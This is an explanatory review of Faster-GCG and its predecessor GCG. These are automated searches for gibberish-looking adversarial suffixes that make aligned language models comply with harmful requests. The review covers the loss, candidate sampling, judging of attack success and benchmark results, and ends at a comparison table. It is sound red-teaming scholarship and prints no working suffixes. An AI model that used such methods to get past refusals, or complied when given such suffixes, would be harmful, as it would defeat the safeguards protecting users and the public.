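# Faster-GCG: a more efficient search for jailbreak suffixes against aligned language models

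## What is GCG, and why does it need so much computation?

Faster-GCG is an algorithm that searches for short strings of text that make a language model more likely to answer a harmful request. The paper first appeared in October 2024, and its authors rewrote it in spring 2026. The algorithm modifies an older attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced GCG in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) and used it to get harmful answers from the open chat model Vicuna-7B on 99 of 100 test requests. Most later work on automated attacks of this type starts from GCG. *Claudini* (2026), a project in which AI agents write new attack algorithms, counts more than 30 methods derived from it.

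A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, word fragments or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further to follow instructions and decline harmful ones. Researchers in this field call the result an aligned model, meaning only that it refuses direct requests for things like a phishing email. A jailbreak is an input that gets past the refusal. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, using role-play and invented scenarios, which took ingenuity and often stopped working. GCG instead runs an automated search for an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that usually looks like gibberish, and adds it to the unchanged request.

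### What the attacker has

GCG is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker has the target model's parameters (the numbers learned in training) and can use them to compute gradients. Anyone can attack an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama-2 this way. Outsiders do not have the parameters of a closed model such as GPT-4, so they must optimise a suffix on an open model and hope it also works on the closed one. This is called a transfer attack.

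In the 2026 version of Faster-GCG, the attacker may put anything in the user's message but may not alter the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), alter the markup that separates the user's turn from the model's, or write the first words of the model's reply. Someone who held the model's weights could do all of this, or could retrain the model. The restrictions make the experiment a test of what a user's message can do on its own.

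### Why text is harder to search than images

Researchers had been fooling image classifiers for years before GCG. An image is a grid of numbers, so an attacker can compute the gradient, which is how fast some measure of failure would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The attacker moves every pixel a little in the direction that helps the attack, recomputes the gradient and repeats, and the result is always a valid image.

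Tokens can't be changed in such small steps. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, with nothing in between them. The model converts each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers, and an attacker can compute a gradient for that vector. But a small step from one token's embedding nearly always lands on a vector that matches no token, so the attacker can't type it. Trying every suffix is also infeasible, because there are about 10<sup>90</sup> possible 20-token suffixes.

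Some earlier methods searched in a continuous space and converted the result back into tokens. Zou and colleagues tested two of them, PEZ and GBDA, on the hard task of making a model output an exact harmful string. Both methods failed on all 100 strings with Vicuna-7B and with Llama-2-7B-Chat. GCG, which handles only real tokens, succeeded on 88 strings with Vicuna-7B and 57 with Llama-2-7B-Chat.

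### One step of the search

The search needs a number to push down. GCG's authors chose a target string, a compliant opening that begins "Sure, here is" and then restates the request. The loss is the negative log-probability that the model assigns to this opening. For an input x and a target of H tokens t<sub>1</sub> to t<sub>H</sub>:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

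A loss near zero means that the model would almost certainly start its reply this way. The attacker hopes that once the model has begun to comply, it will continue. A complete harmful answer would be a worse target because it would require the model to give one specific answer when many are possible. Targeting only the first word, "Sure", is too loose because a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also achieve a low loss.

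GCG starts from a suffix of 20 placeholder tokens and repeats the same step, which begins by computing a gradient for each position in the suffix. To do this, it writes the token at that position as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the current token and 0 everywhere else. The gradient with respect to this vector has one number for every token in the vocabulary. If g<sub>v</sub> is the number for token v and g<sub>c</sub> the number for the current token c, then replacing c with v should change the loss by roughly g<sub>v</sub> − g<sub>c</sub>. Since g<sub>c</sub> is the same for every possible replacement, the tokens with the most negative g<sub>v</sub> look like the best replacements.

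At each position, GCG keeps the K most promising tokens. With the original K of 256 and 20 positions, this gives 5,120 possible single-token replacements. GCG then draws a batch of B = 512 candidates. For each one, it picks a position at random and then a token uniformly at random from that position's list, so the token ranked 256th is as likely to be picked as the token ranked first. Each candidate is a complete suffix that differs from the current one in a single token. GCG runs the model on every candidate, computes the true loss, and keeps the candidate with the lowest loss. The published algorithm replaces the current suffix with that candidate even when the candidate is worse.

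GCG's closest forerunner is AutoPrompt (2020). *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) places it at the start of this line of work. AutoPrompt used the same kind of gradient shortlist as GCG, but at each step it chose one position in advance and tested replacements only there.

### Where the computation goes

Zou and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps with 512 candidates per step, or 256,000 evaluations of the model for one request. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark for jailbreak attacks and defences, lists the same number of queries for GCG. *TROPT* (2026), a software framework for this kind of text search, still benchmarks GCG with 512 candidates drawn from the top 256 tokens. A suffix meant to work on many requests takes even more computation, because GCG has to test each candidate on every request in the training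 set, up to 25 of them in the original experiments.

GCG spends nearly all of this computation on testing candidates. Each step computes one gradient, which takes a forward pass and a backward pass through the model. By the usual rule of thumb, a forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token and a backward pass about four, so a gradient takes as much computation as three forward passes. Each step also tests 512 candidates, with one forward pass for each. The gradient therefore accounts for about 3 parts in 515, or 0.6%, of the step's computation. Zou and colleagues call the candidate tests "by far the dominant computation". Reducing the batch from 512 candidates to 64 would remove about 87% of the work.

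GCG tests many candidates because the gradient is a poor guide to which token replacements will lower the loss. The gradient describes how the loss responds to a tiny change in the one-hot vector, but replacing a token is a large change that brings in a different embedding. The predicted ranking can be badly wrong, so GCG tests candidates exactly to catch the errors. Faster-GCG aims to reduce this part of the computation by choosing better candidates, so that it can test fewer.

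A full GCG run against Llama-2-7B took 49 minutes on a single RTX 3090 graphics card in the 2026 version's timings. At that rate, a benchmark of 100 requests would take more than three days on the same card. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) had earlier tried to shorten GCG's running time by using a small draft model to screen candidates before the large model evaluated them. Running time also depends on the implementation. *TROPT*'s version of GCG finished the same 500-step runs 2.5 times faster than another implementation, nanoGCG, on Google's Gemma-3-12B. Counting evaluations is a more consistent way to compare algorithms, though it leaves out any extra work a method does between evaluations.

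### What counts as success

The loss measures how likely the model is to begin with a polite opening such as "Sure, here is". A low loss doesn't guarantee a harmful answer, because the model may then refuse or drift into nonsense. In the 2026 version's tests with a smaller batch of 64, plain GCG reached a lower average loss on Llama-2-7B (0.350) than on Gemma-3-4B (0.485), yet its success rate was 58.2% on Llama and 80.6% on Gemma. When Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on four open models, its success against other models rose for the first half of the run and then declined, even though the loss on the original four was still falling slowly.

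A person or program therefore has to judge the replies, and the attack success rate (ASR) depends a good deal on the judge. The simplest method is to search each reply for refusal phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) uses a list of phrases taken from the GCG work, and counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of them. The list includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also the words "illegal" and "OpenAI", so the method misses harmful answers that call the act illegal. It also counts fluent gibberish as a successful attack.

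Chao and colleagues compared judges on 300 prompts and replies that three experts had labelled. The phrase list agreed with the experts' majority 56% of the time and marked 64.2% of the harmless replies as jailbreaks. GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B, each with a written grading prompt, agreed with the majority about 90% of the time. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) had reported better results for the phrase list, with around 80% agreement and a 23% false positive rate. That test used only harmful requests, whereas a third of the later set consists of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. The phrase list marks a normal helpful reply to a harmless question as a jailbreak because it contains no refusal, which probably explains part of the difference. The 23% figure is more relevant to attacks on harmful requests, and it is still large compared with the few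 percentage points that often separate one attack from another.

Human ratings are the standard for checking other judges, but human raters are slow and do not fully agree with each other. In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts labelled 700 replies and agreed on 93% of them, while three language models agreed with one or other expert on 89% to 97%. Model judges are therefore a reasonable substitute, though which one is best seems to depend on the sample. The judge released with HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, reached only 78% agreement in Chao and colleagues' comparison but did better than a GPT-4 judge in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026).

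The choice of judge can change which methods look good. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* reports that one GCG variant was competitive when the judge checked only how the reply began, but that its advantage was limited when the judge considered meaning. The 2026 version of Faster-GCG uses two model judges, converts their grades to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them, so its "success rate" is a mean harmfulness score. It also tries the ten lowest-loss suffixes for each request and keeps the best result, which can raise the score but not lower it.

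All this makes success rates from different papers hard to compare. For GCG against Llama-2-7B-Chat, Zou and colleagues reported 56% on individual requests. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, reported 40% with a GPT-4 judge. The 2026 version of *Faster-GCG* reports 65.5% at the full batch of 512. The requests and the scoring both differ, so it is unclear how much of the spread comes from the judge.

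Those requests mostly come from two collections. Zou and colleagues built AdvBench, which has 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce exactly and 500 harmful behaviours, written as instructions. JBB-Behaviors, the dataset inside JailbreakBench, is smaller and more carefully chosen. It has 100 distinct behaviours in ten categories, each with a ready-made target string, plus 100 harmless counterparts on the same topics. Chao and colleagues wrote 55% of the behaviours themselves and took 18% from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition. Because of that overlap, good results on AdvBench and JBB-Behaviors are not wholly independent evidence that an attack works. Some entries may also be too easy, so an attack's success rate is more informative when compared with the rate for the same requests without the attack. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* found that the plain JBB-Behaviors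 requests often succeed on older models and sometimes on newer ones, possibly because some requests no longer break the developers' updated policies.

### The two versions of Faster-GCG

The 2026 version is by Xiao Li, Wei Zhang, Zhuhong Li, Qiongxiu Li, Shei Pern Chua, BingZe Lee, Jinghao Cui, Yifan Huang and Xiaolin Hu. In the abstract, they report that a satisfactory attack takes 256,000 evaluations with GCG and 32,000 with their method. This version replaced *Faster-GCG* (2024) under the same entry on the preprint server, so a link to the paper now opens the later version by default. The two versions share a basic idea but differ in how they sample candidates, which models they attack, how they score the replies and what improvement they report. Because they also share a name, a figure quoted for "Faster-GCG" without a date could come from either.

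## How does Faster-GCG change the search?

Faster-GCG keeps GCG's basic step but changes which suffixes it tests. It penalises tokens whose embeddings lie far from the current token's, tests the best-scoring tokens more often, and keeps a record so that it never tests a suffix twice. Both versions of the paper make these three changes. The 2024 version also replaced GCG's loss, but the 2026 version restored it.

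### A penalty on distance

GCG ranks the possible replacements for a token by g<sub>v</sub>, the entry for token v in the one-hot gradient. To see when this ranking is reliable, write **x**<sub>c</sub> for the embedding of the current token, **x**<sub>v</sub> for the embedding of a possible replacement, and ∇L for the gradient of the loss with respect to **x**<sub>c</sub>. By the chain rule, g<sub>v</sub> is the dot product of ∇L and **x**<sub>v</sub>. The predicted change in the loss, g<sub>v</sub> − g<sub>c</sub>, is therefore the dot product of ∇L with the displacement **x**<sub>v</sub> − **x**<sub>c</sub>. This is the linear term of a first-order Taylor expansion:

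$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}_v) \approx \mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}_c) + \nabla\mathcal{L}^{\top}(\mathbf{x}_v - \mathbf{x}_c)$$

The expansion replaces the curved loss surface with a plane tangent to it at the current token. The approximation is close near that token, but its worst-case error grows roughly with the square of the distance. Most replacements are far away because the embeddings of a trained model are scattered, and GCG's ranking doesn't account for this. It even favours distant tokens. If two tokens lie in the same helpful direction, the one twice as far away gets twice the predicted improvement.

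The 2024 version of *Faster-GCG* adds the distance to the score, multiplied by a weight w:

$$\hat{g}_v = g_v + w\,\lVert \mathbf{x}_v - \mathbf{x}_c \rVert$$

Lower scores are better. Suppose one token has a predicted loss change of −1.2 and lies at a distance of 1, while another has a predicted change of −2.0 at a distance of 3. GCG ranks the distant token higher. With w = 0.5, the distance penalty brings the scores to −0.7 for the near token and −0.5 for the distant one, so the near token ranks higher.

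A little algebra shows what else the penalty does. Let θ be the angle between the displacement and the direction in which the loss falls fastest. Then the penalised score, measured relative to keeping the current token, is

$$\hat{g}_v - \hat{g}_c = \lVert \mathbf{x}_v - \mathbf{x}_c \rVert \,\bigl(w - \lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}\rVert\cos\theta\bigr)$$

A replacement scores better than the current token only if cos θ is greater than w divided by the length of the gradient, so the penalty filters tokens by direction as well as distance. If w exceeds the gradient's length, every replacement scores worse than no change, and the ranking tends to favour the nearest tokens whether or not they help.

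In the 2024 version, the best weight on Llama-2-7B-Chat was 4, and Li and colleagues describe the results as fairly insensitive to the choice. (Their main text and appendix differ on which of two models used a weight of 4 and which used 5.) In the sensitivity test in the 2026 version, which calls the weight λ, the success rate was 59.2% with no penalty (λ = 0) and 58.8% at λ = 30. A heavy penalty was thus no better than none, although the accompanying text describes the improvement as consistent.

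The Taylor argument was published before Faster-GCG. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks with Diversity Guidance* (2024) presented it in March and traced the approximation to HotFlip, a 2018 attack on text classifiers. In May, *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (2024) discussed the same gap between the gradient and the real effect of replacing a token, and proposed refining the gradient with techniques from attacks on image classifiers. Faster-GCG adds a particular correction that takes almost no extra computation.

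In *TAO-Attack*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) start from the same expansion but diagnose the fault differently. They point out that a dot product mixes direction with step size, so a token can rank highly because it is far away, even though it points well off the direction of descent. Their method first shortlists tokens by cos θ, then uses the predicted improvement. The two diagnoses are related, since a penalty proportional to distance also sets a minimum for cos θ.

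### Does the penalty improve the ranking?

The 2026 version of *Faster-GCG* directly tests how well the predicted ranking of candidate tokens matches their ranking by true loss. Li and colleagues ran the search for 100 steps on a one-token suffix and compared the two rankings for the 64 shortlisted tokens at every tenth step, which gave 640 samples. They measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The coefficient was 0.044 with the gradient alone and 0.285 with the distance penalty at λ = 10.

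Two unrelated rankings of 640 samples would often have a correlation of about 0.04, positive or negative, so GCG's order within the shortlist was no better than chance in this test. The penalised order was clearly better than chance, but a correlation of 0.285 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in rank. The test also covers only tokens already in the top 64 of a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and the gradient may be much better at picking out those tokens than at ordering them. It is also unclear how well the result carries over to a 20-token suffix, where the effect of one replacement depends on the other 19 tokens.

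Other experiments suggest that the gradient helps, but less than one might expect. *PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a modified GCG called GCG++ and also tested it without the gradient, choosing replacements at random. On Llama-2-7B, the success rate after 1,000 steps was 94% with the gradient and 78% without it, counting only replies that reproduced the target string exactly. The random version also outperformed the original GCG, which scored 56%, but that comparison favors random search because GCG++ also used a target string better suited to Llama-2's formatting. That change alone raised GCG from 56% to 76%.

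*TROPT* made a similar comparison on four newer models, ranking 14 search methods by the loss they reached with the computation per run capped. An attack that used a random tensor in place of the gradient had a mean rank of about 5, which was not significantly different from GCG's 4.5. The same attack with a real gradient had a mean rank of about 3, a statistically significant improvement over the random tensor. So a search can rank about as well as GCG without a gradient, and GCG seems to use its gradient less effectively than it could.

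### Testing the best candidates more often

GCG samples uniformly from its shortlist, which is reasonable if the shortlist's order is uninformative but wastes information if the penalty makes the order somewhat informative.

The 2024 version of *Faster-GCG* removes chance from the search entirely. It cycles through the 20 positions, testing the best-scoring token at each, then the next best at each, until the batch is full. It has no fixed shortlist, but with a batch of 256 it tests 12 or 13 tokens per position. It reaches lower-ranked tokens only when the record of earlier tests rules out some higher-ranked ones.

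The 2026 version restores both the shortlist and the element of chance. The probability of drawing the token with rank r from a shortlist of K tokens is

$$P(r) = \frac{(K+1-r)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{s=1}^{K}(K+1-s)^{1/\tau}}$$

The parameter τ controls how strongly the sampling favours the top of the list. Values near zero make it pick the top token almost every time, and larger values bring it closer to uniform sampling. With K = 32 and τ = 0.1, the exponent is 10, so the weights are 32<sup>10</sup> for the top token, 31<sup>10</sup> for the next and so on down to 1. The top token gets about 29% of the draws, compared with 3% under uniform sampling. The top five get 84%, and the bottom half of the list gets less than 0.1%. At τ = 1, the weights fall linearly and the top token gets 6%.

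Some randomness makes sense because the ranking is weak. Even with the penalty, the most useful replacement will often be some way down the list, and a strict order can miss it at every step. Small batches make this worse. The 2026 experiments mostly use a batch of 64, and at that size a strict order would test only the top three or four tokens at each position.

The rule depends only on ranks, so it behaves the same whether the scores are large or small. Xu and colleagues also sample from a shortlist, but with probabilities that depend on the size of the predicted improvement. When the gradient shrinks, the predicted improvements shrink too, and the sampling in their method becomes closer to uniform.

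### A record of tested suffixes

GCG can cycle between the same suffixes. If none of the replacements in its batch lowers the loss of the current suffix A, GCG still moves to the best of them, a slightly worse suffix B. Changing the same token back produces A, which has a lower loss than B, so GCG will probably return to A if it draws that replacement. *Faster-GCG* prevents this by storing every suffix it has tested. If a new candidate is already in the record, the algorithm skips it and draws another. Looking up a suffix takes negligible time compared with running the model.

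The GCG++ attack of Sitawarin and colleagues skipped visited suffixes in February 2024, eight months before Faster-GCG appeared. They listed this among several implementation improvements and gave it little attention, but it matters a great deal in Faster-GCG.

That is surprising at first, because plain GCG repeats few tests. For the 2026 version, Li and colleagues counted repeats in five GCG runs of 100 steps, with a batch of 64 and a shortlist of 32. On average, 5.9% of the tests were repeats, or about 380 of the 6,400 in each run, so removing them would save very little computation.

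The likely explanation is that repeats do much more harm when the sampling is sharp, though this is an inference from the sampling rule and the paper doesn't measure it. When a search returns to suffix A, the gradient and the shortlist are the same as before. If the search draws 64 candidates uniformly from 32 tokens at each of 20 positions, about 10% of its draws on the second visit will repeat draws from the first. With τ = 0.1, about 40% will. The repeats also tend to be the highest-ranked tokens, so the search is more likely to make the same move again. Uniform sampling wastes tests on unpromising tokens, but the variety helps the search escape a loop.

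The 2024 rule cannot escape a loop this way. Without a record of the suffixes already tried, it always generates the same candidates from a given suffix and selects the same one, so a search that returned to an earlier suffix would repeat the same steps until the run ended.

### The Carlini–Wagner loss

The 2024 version also changed the quantity that the search minimises. It used the Carlini–Wagner loss, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced in 2017 for attacks on image classifiers. This loss works with logits, the raw scores that a model computes for every token before converting them into probabilities. For a target token t<sub>i</sub>, with ℓ<sub>j</sub> the logit of token j, it is

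$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CW}} = \max\Bigl\{0,\ \max_{j \neq t_i} \ell_j - \ell_{t_i}\Bigr\}$$

The Carlini–Wagner loss measures how far the target token's score is below that of the highest-scoring alternative, and it is zero once the target token scores highest. Raising the score further is unnecessary if the model always outputs its highest-scoring token, but GCG's usual loss keeps falling as the target token's probability rises. Sitawarin and colleagues adopted the Carlini–Wagner loss because it avoids the vanishing gradients that can arise when a model converts logits into probabilities, and they found that it worked better in their attacks.

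*TROPT* later changed one ingredient of a jailbreak attack at a time on Gemma-3-12B and found no consistent gain from the Carlini–Wagner loss, which typically did slightly worse than the ordinary loss. *TROPT* measured how well a suffix worked on 100 other requests, rather than on the request it was optimised for, so its result doesn't flatly contradict the earlier one. Dropping the Carlini–Wagner loss made the 2026 comparison with GCG cleaner, because both methods now minimise the same quantity.

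### What the ablations show

An ablation removes one part of a method at a time to see how much worse the rest performs. The 2024 version of *Faster-GCG* has one for Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 requests of JBB-Behaviors, with three human raters deciding each result by majority vote:

| Configuration (2024 version) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 34% |
| Without the Carlini–Wagner loss | 28% |
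| Without ordered sampling | 26% |
| Without the distance penalty | 20% |
| Without the record | 14% |

The four drops add up to 48 percentage points, more than the full method's success rate, so they can't be separate contributions that sum to the total. The parts depend on one another. Ordered sampling, for example, needs a reliable ranking and a record to keep it from looping. The smallest drop is six requests out of 100, which could easily be chance, but the 20-point drop from removing the record is less likely to be.

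In the 2026 ablation, again on Llama-2-7B, the full method scores 66.0% on that version's averaged harmfulness scale. Without the record it scores 42.2%, well below plain GCG's 58.2%. So the distance penalty and sharper sampling together make the attack worse unless something stops it from revisiting old suffixes. This also fits the explanation about loops but doesn't prove it. The 5.9% figure is for GCG with uniform sampling, so a more direct test would count repeats under sharp sampling with the record switched off.

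How much the distance penalty contributes is harder to determine, because the 2026 pseudo-code and the ablation are inconsistent. In the pseudo-code, *Faster-GCG* picks its shortlist by raw gradient and uses the penalty only to reorder it. A nearby token that ranks 33rd by raw gradient therefore cannot enter a shortlist of 32, however good its penalised score. If the algorithm then samples uniformly from the shortlist, the order does not matter, so the penalty should have no effect.

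Yet the reported ablation results improve when the penalty is added under uniform sampling. Perhaps the experiment code applied the penalty when choosing the shortlist, which would be closer to the 2024 method. The difference could also be random variation between runs, or part of it could come from the record, since the ablation has no run with the record alone. Running plain GCG with only the record added would show how much of the improvement occurs without the penalty.

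## How large is the gain, and does an independent test confirm it?

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, with both methods given GCG's original budget, Faster-GCG beat GCG by 44 percentage points in the paper's 2024 version and by 1.7 points in the 2026 version. In an independent benchmark from March 2026, Faster-GCG did much worse than GCG on a related but harder task.

### The 2024 results

The 2024 version of *Faster-GCG* compares GCG at its usual 256,000 evaluations per request with Faster-GCG at 25,600 (100 steps of 256 candidates). Three human raters judged the replies to the 100 JBB-Behaviors requests. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG succeeded on 5 requests and Faster-GCG on 34. On Vicuna-13B, which refuses much less reliably, GCG succeeded on 79 and Faster-GCG on 87. When Faster-GCG also had 256,000 evaluations, it succeeded on 49 requests on Llama-2 and 95 on Vicuna.

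The gap on Llama-2 is far too large to be chance. The eight-request gap on Vicuna could be chance, but the 16-request gap at the full budget probably isn't.

The two methods also used different losses, with GCG keeping its usual one and Faster-GCG using the Carlini–Wagner loss, but this seems to explain little of the result. Faster-GCG still succeeded on 28 Llama-2 requests without the Carlini–Wagner loss. In a separate run on 20 requests, where both methods used GCG's loss, Faster-GCG's loss was lower throughout.

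### Five open models in 2026

The 2026 version has a new algorithm and a new experiment. The main comparison uses batches of 64 candidates, for a total of 32,000 per request, and restricts the search to printable ASCII characters. The scores below are averages on the harmfulness scale described earlier, so a score of 66% does not mean that 66 requests succeeded.

| Method (2026 version) | Llama-2-7B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-4B | Average |
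|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 58.2% | 47.7% | 80.6% | 64.5% | 77.9% | 65.8% |
| GCG with probe sampling | 49.4% | 29.4% | 71.8% | 41.5% | – | – |
| I-GCG | 89.6% | 43.1% | 77.1% | 56.1% | 58.2% | 64.8% |
| TAO-Attack | 68.9% | 50.1% | 83.6% | 56.6% | 74.5% | 66.7% |
| Faster-GCG | 66.0% | 54.2% | 81.4% | 67.1% | 78.7% | 69.5% |
| Faster-GCG++ | 71.4% | 77.6% | 84.2% | 68.6% | 88.7% | 78.1% |

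Faster-GCG has a higher success rate than GCG on every model, by 3.7 points on average. Most of that gain comes from Llama-2-7B (7.8 points) and Qwen3-4B (6.5 points). On Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B the gain is only 0.8 points. The loss is also lower on every model, by 8% to 23%. On Qwen3.5-4B it is about 20% lower but the success rate barely changes, another case where the loss only loosely predicts harmful answers.

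The 78.1% in the paper's abstract is the result for Faster-GCG++, which searches for a 40-token string placed before the request. It scores 12.3 points more than GCG on average, but only 3.7 of those points come from the changes to the search. The other 8.6 come from making the string longer and moving it before the request, which adds 23.4 points on Qwen3-4B. Li and colleagues did not run plain GCG with a string of the same length and position, so its gain from that change is unknown. It might well gain about as much, since a longer string gives any search more tokens to optimize.

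### Where other methods win

Jia, Pang and colleagues (2025) introduced I-GCG in *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*. It adds harmful guidance to the target string, replaces several tokens per step and starts the search on hard requests from suffixes found for easier ones. They report a success rate of nearly 100%. In the 2026 comparison, I-GCG beats Faster-GCG by 23.6 points on Llama-2-7B but scores below plain GCG on the other four models.

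The starting suffix may explain much of this pattern. On Llama-2-7B, Li and colleagues started I-GCG from the suffix its developers had released for that model. For the models in the table without a released suffix, they picked one that had converged on a JBB-Behaviors request. I-GCG therefore benefits from earlier searches that aren't included in the budget of 32,000 evaluations. Adding Faster-GCG's search to I-GCG raised its score from 89.6% to 91.7% on Llama-2-7B and from 43.1% to 48.4% on Qwen3-4B, but lowered it from 77.1% to 76.3% on Gemma-3-4B.

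Probe sampling, Zhao and colleagues' method of screening candidates with a small draft model, scores below plain GCG on all four models that have results. But it is meant to save time, and at the same nominal batch size it tests fewer candidates on the large model. The small batch may also have hurt it, because the method measures the draft model's agreement with the large one on a sixteenth of the batch. That is four candidates at a batch size of 64, compared with 32 at 512.

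TAO-Attack combines the direction-first shortlist described earlier with a loss that also penalises refusals. It beats Faster-GCG by 2.9 points on Llama-2-7B and 2.2 on Gemma-3-4B. It trails Faster-GCG on the other three models, and does worse than plain GCG on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-4B.

Some attacks that use no gradients are also competitive. In PAIR, the attack from *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request in ordinary language. PAIR averages 67.4% on the same five models, above GCG and only 2.1 points below Faster-GCG. It reaches 96.8% on Gemma-3-4B and 85.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, higher than any of the white-box methods, but only 42.9% on Llama-2-7B and 47.0% on Qwen3.5-4B. The comparison is loose because PAIR can rewrite the whole message and gets feedback from a judge, whereas GCG can change only its suffix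 and is guided only by the loss. Still, on most of these models, the choice between these two kinds of attack matters far more than the choice between GCG and Faster-GCG.

### The eightfold saving

The claim that Faster-GCG needs an eighth of GCG's computation rests on a comparison on Llama-2-7B:

| Method (2026 version) | Batch of 64, about 7 minutes | Batch of 512, about 49 minutes |
|---|---|---|
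| GCG | 58.2% | 65.5% |
| Faster-GCG | 66.0% | 67.2% |

Faster-GCG with the small batch slightly outscores GCG with the large one. This comparison fairly measures how much computation each method needs to reach a given score, and on this model Faster-GCG does need only about an eighth as much.

But Faster-GCG is no faster than GCG at the same batch size. Both take about seven minutes with a batch of 64. Reducing GCG's batch from 512 to 64 would by itself save the same 42 minutes and keep 89% of the score. Faster-GCG scores 7.8 points higher than GCG in the same seven minutes.

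The ratio also depends on how slowly GCG improves with more computation. GCG gained 7.3 points going from 64 to 512 candidates, or about 2.4 points per doubling. At that rate, a modest lead in score means a large saving in computation, and a smaller lead means a much smaller saving. If GCG improved at the same rate on Gemma-3-4B, it could make up its 0.8-point deficit there with about 26% more computation. The real rate on Gemma could be quite different, but there is no reason to expect a factor of eight on every model.

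With the large batch, Faster-GCG's lead shrinks to 1.7 points, and Faster-GCG gains only 1.2 points from eight times the computation. Both searches seem to be approaching a limit, which probably comes from the fixed target string, the short suffix or the starting point. A more efficient search changes none of these. The model's vulnerability can't be the limit, because I-GCG scores 89.6% on the same model with a batch of 64.

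### Could the difference be noise?

GCG and the 2026 version of Faster-GCG both draw candidates at random, so results vary between runs. To check whether this matters, Li and colleagues ran Faster-GCG++ three times on the first ten requests with Llama-2-7B. The average loss was 0.161, with a standard deviation of 0.020 between runs. They divided that standard deviation by the square root of ten to estimate a value of 0.006 for all 100 requests, and concluded that their result was statistically significant.

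The division is reasonable if the ten requests are typical and the random variation on each is independent. But with only three runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. Even at the high end, the gap in loss between Faster-GCG++ (0.170) and GCG (0.350) would probably be real if GCG varies about as much.

The check doesn't show whether the success rates differ, which matters more. It covers only the loss, for the variant with the longer string on one model, with no repeated runs of GCG. An average of 100 scores between 0 and 1 can have a standard error of nearly 5 points. Testing both methods on the same requests reduces the error of the comparison, but nobody has reported by how much. The 0.8-point leads on Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B are therefore weak evidence by themselves.

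Faster-GCG's lead on all five models is better evidence, since it would happen only about one time in 32 if the two methods were equally good. Its lower loss on each model adds some support. Faster-GCG is probably a slightly better search than GCG in this setting, by a few points on average.

### Why did GCG's own score rise so much?

GCG scored 5% on Llama-2-7B-Chat in the 2024 version. In the 2026 version, it scored 58.2% with an eighth of the computation and 65.5% with the same 256,000 evaluations. The requests come from the same set of 100, and the restriction to printable ASCII should, if anything, make the search harder, so most of the increase must come from other parts of the experiment.

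One difference is the system prompt. In 2024, Li and colleagues used Llama-2's long default prompt, which tells the model to be safe and to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. They noted that a system prompt can act as a defence, and kept the default to measure the practical threat. In 2026, they left the system prompt empty.

The scoring also became more generous. Human raters in 2024 gave each attack a yes or a no, whereas the graded scale used in 2026 gives some credit for a partly harmful reply. Keeping the best of ten suffixes also raises the score, since the 2024 algorithm returned only one. If each suffix independently had a 5% chance of working, at least one of the ten would work about 40% of the time. Suffixes from the same search tend to resemble each other, so the real effect is probably smaller, but it could still be large.

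The 2026 evaluation also samples replies at each model's default temperature, which adds randomness to the wording. In 2024 the open models always output their most likely next token. With ten attempts, the extra randomness gives the attacker more chances to get a harmful reply by luck.

Li and colleagues did not change these conditions one at a time, so it is unknown how much each contributed. The new conditions may also explain part of the fall in Faster-GCG's advantage. Under the 2024 prompt, GCG failed on 95 requests, so a better search could succeed on many more.

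But the two versions also disagree in a way that room for improvement doesn't explain. In 2024, Faster-GCG without its record of tested suffixes scored 14% with a tenth of GCG's budget, nearly three times GCG's score. In 2026, without the record, it scored 16 points below GCG at equal budget. Perhaps the 2024 ordering and loss worked unusually well against the safety prompt, or the 2024 run of GCG was a weak baseline. The published results are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

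### A test on random strings

*Claudini* provides an independent comparison of Faster-GCG with other methods. Before setting AI agents to write new attacks, the researchers implemented 33 published methods and tested them on a pure search problem, with no harmful request and no refusal to overcome. Each method had to find a 15-token input that made a model output ten tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. Because the targets were random, methods could not benefit from openings that a chat model already tends to write, such as "Sure, here is".

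Every method had the same computing budget of 10<sup>17</sup> arithmetic operations, counting both forward and backward passes. On a 7-billion-parameter model that pays for roughly 300,000 candidate evaluations, a little more than GCG's original budget. The researchers then measured the mean loss on random targets that had played no part in developing the new attacks, so lower figures are better:

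| Model | GCG | Faster-GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.62 | 10.65 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.15 | 12.38 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.04 | 15.10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.78 | 3.93 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.55 | 12.09 |
| Average | 4.43 | 10.83 |

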